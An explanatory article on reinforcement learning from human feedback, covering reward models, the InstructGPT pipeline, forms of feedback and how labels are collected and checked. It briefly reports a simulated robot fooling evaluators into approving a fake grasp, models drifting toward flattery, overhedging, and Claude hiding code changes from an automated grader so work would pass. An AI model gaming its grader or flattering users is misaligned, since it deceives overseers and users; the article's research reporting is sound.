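# How human labels, feedback and reward models are used to train AI systems

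## How human judgement enters machine learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. People write example answers, pick the better of two outputs or point out mistakes, and a training procedure uses this input to adjust the system. Researchers developed the modern form on simulated robots and video games in 2017. Since about 2022 it has been a standard part of making the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

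Training needs a target that a computer can calculate, and much of what people want has no such target. For example, developers often trained a summariser to reproduce summaries written by people, then scored it with ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls both of these rough proxies for summary quality. A summary can be good while sharing few phrases with the human-written one, or share most of them and still get the main fact backwards. Safety is even harder to calculate, since the harm in a piece of advice depends on who asks and why. Yet a reader can often tell which of two summaries is better, and RLHF uses such judgements for training. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these recorded preferences are still a proxy for a goal that nobody can write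 down.

### Policies, prompts and rewards

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns the probabilities by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A user supplies text, called the prompt, and the model produces a response. Multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so a language model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule a policy. In RLHF, the policy is the model being trained.

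Two kinds of training can change a model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good responses and adjust it to make those responses more probable. The model learns by imitation, so somebody has to write the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is given a numerical score called the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more probable. This requires a way to score responses, but nobody has to know how to write a good one.

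Textbook reinforcement learning is rather different from the version developers use on language models. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that switches a heater on and off. Each decision changes the room's temperature, which affects the next decision, and the reward is a fixed part of the environment. The thermostat's policy starts out random. In standard RLHF, each episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the policy starts from a pretrained model that already writes fluently. The reward comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how highly people would rate a response.

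### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that can do a backflip, but a backflip is awkward to define for a computer. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward formula that took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height (weight 0.3), the work its joints do (0.1) and its backward speed (0.05). The ordinary idea of a backflip doesn't determine those weights. The formula works, but the resulting backflip is much less elegant than the one OpenAI got from human feedback.

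Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a person's choices. Three processes ran side by side:

- The policy moved the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
- A person watched pairs of clips from the resulting footage, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, marked them as equal or declined to compare them.
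- A reward model learned to give higher totals to the clips that the person preferred, and its scores became the policy's reward.

The robot began by moving at random. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, it did one backflip after another and landed upright.

The reward model reduces the amount of behaviour people have to grade. In that hour, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could have graded by hand, and the reward model graded it instead. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost for a typical Atari game at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing.

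A backflip has no official score, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested its method on tasks that do have one, which was hidden from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free synthetic ones to equally efficient. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human labels. In the driving game Enduro, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning, apparently because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level. The human-feedback results are single runs, and the researchers labelled the backflip themselves, so the evidence that the method can work is stronger than the evidence that it works reliably.

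The experiments also revealed two kinds of failure that researchers still work on. When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the policy soon reached situations that were missing from the reward model's training data. On Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical volleys. Collecting labels throughout training prevented this. In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed that case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

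### From robots to language models

The following year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the technique into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed separating what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. A reward model learns the goal from the user, and the policy learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. A developer can then inspect the goal separately from the behaviour and switch to a better learning algorithm without relearning the goal.

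The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If judging is easier, people can train systems to do things that they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues noted that a bare yes-or-no answer is an exception, because it is about as hard to judge as to produce, although asking for an explanation restores the advantage. The grasping robot suggests a further limit, because judging is easy only when the judge can see what happened. For work too complex to judge unaided, the researchers suggested having already trained agents help people evaluate the next one. They presented all this as research questions with no guarantee of success, and they left out the question of whose preferences a system should follow.

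Researchers next applied human feedback to language models, which learned their labellers' habits as well as their standards. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used 60,000 human labels for summarisation. The researchers had asked labellers only to check that summaries were accurate. The labellers favoured sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy. A year later, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) trained on human feedback outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training. Labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed, which accounts for part of the measured gain but probably not all of it.

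### InstructGPT and the three-stage pipeline

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any request a customer might type. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They trained it in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, reward model training on comparisons, and reinforcement learning against the reward model. About 40 contractors did the labelling.

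| Stage | Training prompts written by labellers | Training prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written response |
| Reward model training | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers had to write many of the early prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, which was poor at following them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same sort, about gravity, relativity and the big bang, which is a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue, while InstructGPT explained that people went to the moon.

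That prompt could go through the whole loop as follows. The scores are invented, and a real prompt may not go through every stage.

1. Demonstration. A labeller receives the prompt and writes a short explanation for a child. The output is one prompt with one good response.
2. Supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3 and roughly 13,000 such examples go in. Out comes a model that answers instructions instead of continuing them.
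3. Sampling. The prompt goes into the fine-tuned model several times. Because the model draws its tokens at random, several different responses come out, say four.
4. Comparison. A labeller receives the prompt and the four responses and ranks them from best to worst. Without ties, the ranking yields six preference pairs, each consisting of two responses and a label for the better one. Nine responses would yield 36.
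5. Reward model training. The preference pairs from all the prompts go in. Out comes a reward model that takes any prompt and response and returns one number. The gap between two numbers encodes a prediction: if one explanation scores 1.4 and another 0.4, the reward model puts the chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one at about 73%.
6. Reinforcement learning. Only the prompt goes in. The policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, writes a new explanation, and the reward model gives it 1.4. The training program then subtracts a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of its starting point. With a penalty of 0.1, the reward is 1.3. A learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the policy, and a slightly different policy comes out.
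7. Repetition. Developers can sample from the improved policy, collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, although most of their comparisons concerned responses from supervised models.

The headline result was about size. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. At equal size the gap was wide: they chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt also contained worked examples to steer it. The extra training was cheap by comparison. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model together used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (That figure leaves out the cost of the labels.)

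Because the main measure was labellers' preference, Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of 40 people. A separate group who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Made-up information also fell from 41% of responses to 21% on tasks where the answer should rely only on supplied text. But the model people prefer is not always the more truthful one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger versions improved. The models also hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced the answer that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility.

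### Human judgement in 2026

Developers now use verifiable rewards alongside reward models trained on preferences. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert traces the shift through published training recipes. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied mainly on automatic checks. Its developers ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until results stopped improving, and added preference-based reward models for general requests near the end. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, each with heavy reinforcement learning in its own field, and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills.

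People still guide training, but more of their work now comes before individual examples are labelled. They write prompts, tests and rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a model can use to grade a response. They also label samples to check whether an automatic judge agrees with them. Some guidance is written as a document, such as the text Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which sets out the values its later training aims for. Automatic checks have not solved the problem seen with the grasping robot. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that during some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work so that the work would pass.

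It is hard to establish how much human feedback the leading developers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, states that the company engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says that the training data may also include users' feedback and bug reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material, alongside instruction tuning data and reinforcement learning data. Google's (2026) training-data summary for Gemini, as archived in July, uses the same wording. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.2 models as trained partly on information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes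 in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, models or programs. None of these statements gives the number of comparisons or workers, or the share of preference labels that came from a model. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues reported the exact number of prompts in their datasets in 2022.

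## The forms human feedback takes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short email to a landlord about a broken boiler. A labeller could write a good email, choose between two drafts, score one, fix its mistakes or explain what is wrong with it. These tasks produce different kinds of data, which can be used to train different kinds of models.

| Form | What the person does | What goes into the dataset | What it can train | What it leaves out |
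|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a good response or performs the task | One prompt and one response | The policy, by imitation | Which mistakes matter most |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two responses | A winner and a loser | A reward model, or the policy directly | Whether either response is any good |
| Ranking | Orders several responses | An order, which splits into pairs | The same | How large the gaps are |
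| Rating | Scores one response, one step of it or one rubric item | A number | A reward model that predicts the number | What another labeller would mean by that number |
| Edit or correction | Repairs a response, or takes over from a robot | The original and the repaired version | The policy by imitation, or a reward model | Faults the person left alone |
| Written critique | Describes strengths and faults | Text | A model that writes judgements | A score, until something converts the text into one |
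| Thumb up or down | Clicks a button | One response and one bit | The policy or a reward model | The reason, and any alternative |

### Demonstrations and edits

A demonstration shows every word of a good response, but someone has to be able to give the demonstration. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert. Some robots are also hard to demonstrate with because they have more moving parts than a simple controller can handle.

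An edit starts from the model's own output, so it targets mistakes the model makes. Developers can train the policy to imitate the edited email, or train a reward model to score the edited version above the original. The pair is informative because the two texts differ only where the editor saw a problem. Editors tend to keep a draft's structure, though, so they may improve the sentences in an email that takes the wrong approach without changing the approach.

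### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

Labellers use the same rating scale differently. For example, one labeller might give two drafts 4 and 3 out of 5, while a stricter one gives them 3 and 2. They agree about which draft is better. But if the first had seen only the weaker draft and the second only the stronger, both drafts would be rated 3, and the dataset wouldn't show which was better. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both drafts.

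Comparisons don't measure responses against an absolute standard. As Lambert points out, the chosen response can be wrong as long as the other one is worse. Developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated response with a lower-rated one, but they can't tell from pairs alone whether either response was good enough to use.

In many interfaces, labellers rate how much better one response is than the other. A 5-point preference scale runs from "A much better" through "A better", "tie" and "B better" to "B much better". An 8-point scale has four strengths of preference for each response and no tie option, so the labeller has to choose one.

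There are reasonable arguments for and against letting labellers declare a tie. When two drafts are equally good, a forced choice is close to random or reflects a minor preference, such as which greeting the labeller likes. But a tie option also lets tired labellers skip hard pairs, and training methods that need a winner have to discard ties. Other methods can use them, as when Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip.

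Even when labellers give graded answers, developers usually keep only "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work did this with answers collected on an 8-point scale. The standard reward model's training loss requires only a winner and a loser. The grades are also unreliable because, as with ratings, "much better" means different things to different people. Training still recovers some of the lost information, since a kind of response that wins nearly every comparison ends up with a far higher score than one that wins slightly more than half. But each comparison counts equally in training, whether the labeller's preference was strong or slight.

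The six pairs from InstructGPT's rankings of four responses follow from a general rule: n responses contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For four emails ranked A, B, C, D, they are:

- A over B, A over C, A over D
- B over C, B over D
- C over D

If the labeller picks only the best, the dataset gets n − 1 pairs, here the three in the first line, and no information about the order of B, C and D. Image generators such as Midjourney collect this kind of record when a user selects one image from a set. The six pairs from a full ranking give less information than six separate judgments, because a labeller who wrongly puts A first can get three of the pairs wrong.

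Comparisons may not make the best training data, though they are commonly used. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback across ten simulated robot and driving tasks. They treated a correction as preferred to the original behaviour and a demonstration as preferred to random behaviour. Other kinds of feedback matched comparisons and sometimes outperformed them. However, programs with access to the true reward generated all the feedback, so the experiment can't test the main argument for comparisons, which is that people find them easier to make.

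### Thumbs up or down

Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. This feedback is cheap to collect and comes from real use, but users who click may not resemble those who don't. Users may also favor flattering responses, which became a problem in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI had trained partly on this feedback.

Thumbs don't arrive in pairs, so a method built on winners and losers can't use them as they are. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single responses labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who described how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. With the default weights, the loss is:

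- for a good response, 1 − σ(β(r − z))
- for a bad response, 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Here r measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the model it started from, on a logarithmic scale. The baseline z is the average of r over the policy's own responses, β sets the sensitivity, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. If β = 0.1, z = 2 and a response has r = 12, then σ(β(r − z)) = σ(1), which is about 0.73. If a user liked the response, the loss is 0.27, and training can reduce it only a little further. If the user disliked it, the loss is 0.73, and training lowers the response's probability.

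If the policy makes crude changes that raise the probability of many responses at once, the baseline z rises too, so the policy makes no progress that way. The curve also flattens at both ends, so a response very far from the baseline has little influence. This protects against mistaken labels, but it can also weaken the effect of correct examples that are hard to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. KTO did as well as DPO or better on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair. KTO also worked with imbalanced data. In one experiment, it still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and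 gave the rest more weight.

The researchers made the labels in these tests by splitting up preference pairs and marking each winner good and each loser bad. No users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so the results are better evidence for the loss function than for the usefulness of such ratings.

### Feedback while a system acts

In all of these forms, the person judges finished work, but in Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, a person watches a program act and presses one key to reward it or another to punish it. TAMER learns to predict the person's key presses from the situation and the action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Knox and Stone assumed that the person has already considered where an action leads, so TAMER doesn't add up future rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It learns nothing when the person presses no key, since they may have stopped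 paying attention.

People react slowly, so TAMER has to match each key press to earlier actions. In Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the program acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and spread the credit evenly across that window. An action that falls entirely within the window gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

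Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris by giving it feedback. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game, while an earlier learning program needed about 120 games to reach 50. Programs that learned without human feedback did far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

A key press can signal that a system has made a mistake, but not what it should have done. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an expert supplies the right action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* because errors compound when a policy only imitates demonstrations. One mistake leads to a situation the expert never got into, where the policy has no example to follow and makes further mistakes. Over T steps with an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes can reach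 T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

DAgger works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, mistakes included.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each situation the policy reached.
4. Add these examples to the old ones, retrain and repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps of expert driving didn't help a policy trained by plain imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and included no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track by the fifteenth round.

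On real robots, an operator often takes over when something goes wrong and then hands control back. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *BEE* that these corrections are precise in some directions and loose in others. An operator plugging in a phone charger might line it up the same way every time but approach at varying speeds. Their system predicts both the correction a person would make and how much it would vary in each direction. The penalty for deviating from that correction is the deviation divided by the predicted spread, squared. A deviation of 2 mm gets a penalty of 4 where corrections typically vary by 1 mm, but only 0.25 where they vary by 4 mm. The policy therefore stays close to the operator's corrections where they are consistent and can look for better actions where they vary.

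This approach succeeded 91.2% of the time across three real tasks and one simulated task. RLT, an earlier method that doesn't separate the consistent parts of a correction from the variable ones, succeeded 57.5% of the time with the same amount of new robot data. Part of the gain comes from faster learning, since RLT's success rate on phone charging rose from 58.3% to 96.7% when it had about three times the data.

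### Learning from written critiques

A critique gives the reasons for a judgment, which a comparison leaves out. Those reasons matter when developers train a model to act as a judge. A generative reward model writes an assessment of two responses and then picks the better one. Developers usually reward it when its choice matches the human label. Because there are only two choices, a random guess is right half the time, so the model often gets full reward despite bad reasoning.

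*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI judge and a human compared two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. Both preferred the first response, but the judge chose it for its structure and called both factually correct, while the human chose it because the second contained historical errors. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. These rates may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human one, even if it identified a different, real fault.

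To correct the problem, Wang and colleagues gave the judge a higher reward when its reasons matched a human's. A language model extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the judge found. If the human made three points, the judge made four and two match, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3 and the F1 score is 0.57. The reward for a correct choice is 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. The reward for a wrong choice is 0, however good the critique. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a second model to predict the bonus for examples that had only a preference label.

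The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge was right 63.4% of the time on average across seven test sets, compared with 59.0% for the best earlier generative judge built on the same model. (The paper reports 64.8% overall, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The same training without the critique bonus reached 61.6%, so the bonus added about two points. With 32 billion parameters, the new judge scored 73.0% and its best predecessor 70.4%. GPT-5, without special training as a judge, scored 74.6%.

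The benefit looked larger when Wang and colleagues used the judges to train other models. They trained one policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge and another with the version without critiques. Four AI models then compared the two policies' responses. On average, they chose the first policy's response 52% of the time and the second's 39%, and the rest were ties. The first policy also wrote shorter responses, so length doesn't explain the preference.

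### Conversations

Most preference data about a conversation covers only the last response. Labellers can instead choose between responses at every turn, and the conversation then normally continues from the chosen one. Lambert describes how developers split such a conversation into one training example per turn, with the earlier exchanges included in each prompt. Long conversations therefore supply more examples than short ones and can skew the data. The record also never includes how the conversation would have continued from a rejected response, even if it would have gone better.

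Conversations make it harder to decide who should judge the responses. The person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted, but may prefer a response that agrees with them, which would teach the model to flatter. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether someone else should judge. This is easy to arrange for a single prompt, but in a live conversation the first person would have to wait for the second at every turn, which Lambert considers impractical. He lists the choice of judge among the open research questions.

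## How labels are commissioned, collected and checked

Developers usually buy labels from a vendor, a company that recruits labellers, assigns them work and delivers the results in batches. OpenAI used Scale AI for its 2019 experiments with language models and had added Surge AI by 2021. The developer still chooses the prompts, writes the instructions and decides which labels to discard.

### Prompts, instructions and interfaces

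Labellers can only judge responses to the prompts they receive, so developers choose the prompts first. They can take them from real conversations or pay people to write them. Real conversations contain many similar requests, so developers can group the prompts by topic, language and difficulty and sample from each group to keep the dataset varied.

Instructions have to tell labellers which quality matters more when two conflict. A labeller might compare two emails to a landlord about a broken boiler, one polite but missing the date it broke, the other complete but containing an empty threat. Without a rule, each labeller decides which fault is worse. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, even though it can conflict with avoiding harm. Written rules don't cover every case, so developers often add examples. According to *Fine-Tuning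 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers gave the labelling company Scale AI about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. The InstructGPT researchers also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room.

*WebGPT* (2021) gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI recruited contractors to help train a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. Those who passed earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per task, which gave them less reason to rush. Comparing two answers took about 10 minutes. Five of the 56 contractors produced around half the data, so a dataset can depend on a few people's judgment even when many took part.

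The interface can also affect the labels. If labellers tend to favour whichever response appears first, a model that always appears first will look better than it is, so OpenAI randomised the order in its 2019 evaluations. Other effects are harder to remove. Lambert notes that people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it answers too quickly, and that researchers have barely studied how small interface changes affect users.

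### A six-week contract

Lambert describes a typical small contract for preference data, worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. Finding a vendor can be difficult because good labellers are scarce and vendors favour large or famous customers, sometimes giving them discounts on the first batches. Some vendors have failed to deliver until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Customers may need to book specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

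Once the developer and vendor have agreed on the instructions, the vendor delivers a batch every week. The developer uses the first batches to find misunderstandings and revise the instructions, and discards a larger share of the data than it will later. It also trains on what remains, because labels can look sensible and still fail to improve the model. By week four or five, the developer hopes to see a clear improvement. If its training software isn't ready, it can't tell whether the data is helping, but labels keep arriving under the contract. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

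If three people judge each pair and each person takes 10 minutes, as in *WebGPT*, a pair takes half an hour of labour. At an illustrative $50 an hour, that costs $25, so $500,000 pays for at most 20,000 pairs, and fewer after the vendor's margin and any discarded batches.

### Why labels go stale

A preference label applies to two particular responses, but training changes the kind of response the model writes. Suppose an early model's emails often leave out the tenant's address, and labellers mark them down for it. A later model always includes the address but sometimes invents a legal deadline. None of the old pairs shows that mistake, so the old labels do little to help a reward model recognise it. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem on Pong when they collected every label at the start.

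For this reason, developers prefer on-policy data, meaning here labels on responses from the current model or a closely related one. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A developer can't easily postpone collection until a better model is ready, because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Demonstrations stay useful longer because people write them, so they don't depend on what the current model produces.

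Lambert cites research in favour of on-policy data but adds that the need for it is poorly documented. How quickly labels lose their value probably depends on how much the model has changed.

### Checking the labels

The most direct check uses questions with known answers. Developers label some items themselves, mix them into the ordinary work and count how often each labeller gives the same answer. For *WebGPT*, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons that every labeller also did. Shorter tests are less precise. A labeller who is right 80% of the time will score between 72% and 88% on a 25-question test about two times in three. On a 100-question test, the equivalent range is 76% to 84%.

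For preferences, though, the "known" answer is often just the researchers' opinion. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached 95% only when they had discussed the comparisons. A labeller who fails such a test may be careless or have different taste from the researchers.

Developers can also give the same item to several people and compare their labels. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement among labellers and agreement with experts as standard ways to screen labellers. The first shows whether labellers are consistent with one another, and the second shows whether they apply the intended standard.

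Raw agreement is misleading because two people who choose at random will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two labellers agree on 73 of 100 pairs and chance alone would give 50, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

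Chance agreement can differ from 50%. If both labellers chose the first response 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. The same 73 agreements would then give a kappa of only 0.16.

Several OpenAI datasets have similar agreement rates. The last column assumes that chance agreement is 50%.

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
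| Summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| *WebGPT*, 2021 | Labellers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| *WebGPT*, 2021 | Labellers with researchers | 74% | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Separate evaluation labellers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The comparison is rough because the projects used different tasks and counted ties differently. Still, more than a quarter of judgments conflict even in carefully run projects. Screening doesn't obviously fix this, since the separate InstructGPT group, which hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labellers did.

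Extra labels help if the disagreements are mostly random mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent mistakes would produce almost the same gain. If everyone, researchers included, independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, any two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. But the developer could have used the same money to label three different pairs once each.

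Majority voting treats a careful labeller and a careless one alike. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each person's reliability without any known answers. They developed it for medical records, where clinicians may record different things about the same patient. For preference pairs, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
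2. Estimate how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake, judged against those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving reliable labellers more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and two other labellers are each right 60% of the time. Ana prefers draft A, and the others prefer draft B. If each draft was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1. The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being better, although B won the vote. Because the method estimates each kind of mistake separately, it can also detect a labeller who tends to choose the first response.

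The method needs labellers to judge some of the same pairs, and it assumes that each pair has one right answer and that people make mistakes independently. If most labellers favour long responses, it will rate the few who ignore length as unreliable. It also cannot represent disagreement that comes from people's values.

Expert review can catch mistakes that labellers share. When labellers judged OpenAI's 2019 summaries, for example, they consistently favoured copied sentences, and measuring their agreement alone would not have exposed the problem. Reviewing everything is expensive, particularly when only another lawyer can check a lawyer's work, so developers tend to check only some of it. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that choose the best-performing labellers as "super raters" to keep quality high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns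 against evaluating a model with the same labellers who trained it, since the model may have learned to exploit quirks in their judgement.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how NVIDIA built a large dataset. The researchers took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They generated the responses with 17 models, using two different models for each prompt, and removed potentially unsafe material.

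More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited and managed the labellers for general, science and coding tasks, and a vendor called Translated did the same for tasks in languages other than English. Science labellers needed a relevant degree, coding labellers needed to have worked as software engineers, and multilingual labellers needed to be fluent. They could search the web but not use language models.

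Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose from six options, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or marked neither response as valid. They also gave a reason in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues then filtered the results:

- They removed any pair for which at least one person had marked neither response as valid.
- They kept the three scores closest to one another.
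- They removed the pair if those three scores still differed by more than 2.
- They averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

These invented cases show how the rules work:

| Scores | Closest three | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Average 2.33, recorded as 2 |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | Average 0.33, recorded as a tie |
| −2, 1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 | Removed, because the scores differ by 4 |

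In the second case, two of three people preferred the second response, but the dataset records a tie. Wang and colleagues left ties out when training reward models. The final dataset has 40,476 pairs: 18,638 general, 4,918 science, 8,857 coding and 8,063 multilingual. NVIDIA publishes the individual scores and reasons from up to three people alongside each overall score, so other researchers can combine them differently.

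Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, far above those for the OpenAI datasets, but the figures aren't comparable. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between "better" and "much better" lowers it only slightly. They also calculated it after removing outlying scores and disputed pairs. They attribute the result partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

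The choice of vendor may have affected the labels too. Scale AI's labellers tended to give clear verdicts, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the responses differed less.

The instructions probably had an effect too. Labellers judging code had to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the coding labels picked the better program 54.8% of the time on one test, barely above chance, while one trained on the general, science and coding labels together reached 66.7%. The test counted only correctness, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the low score.

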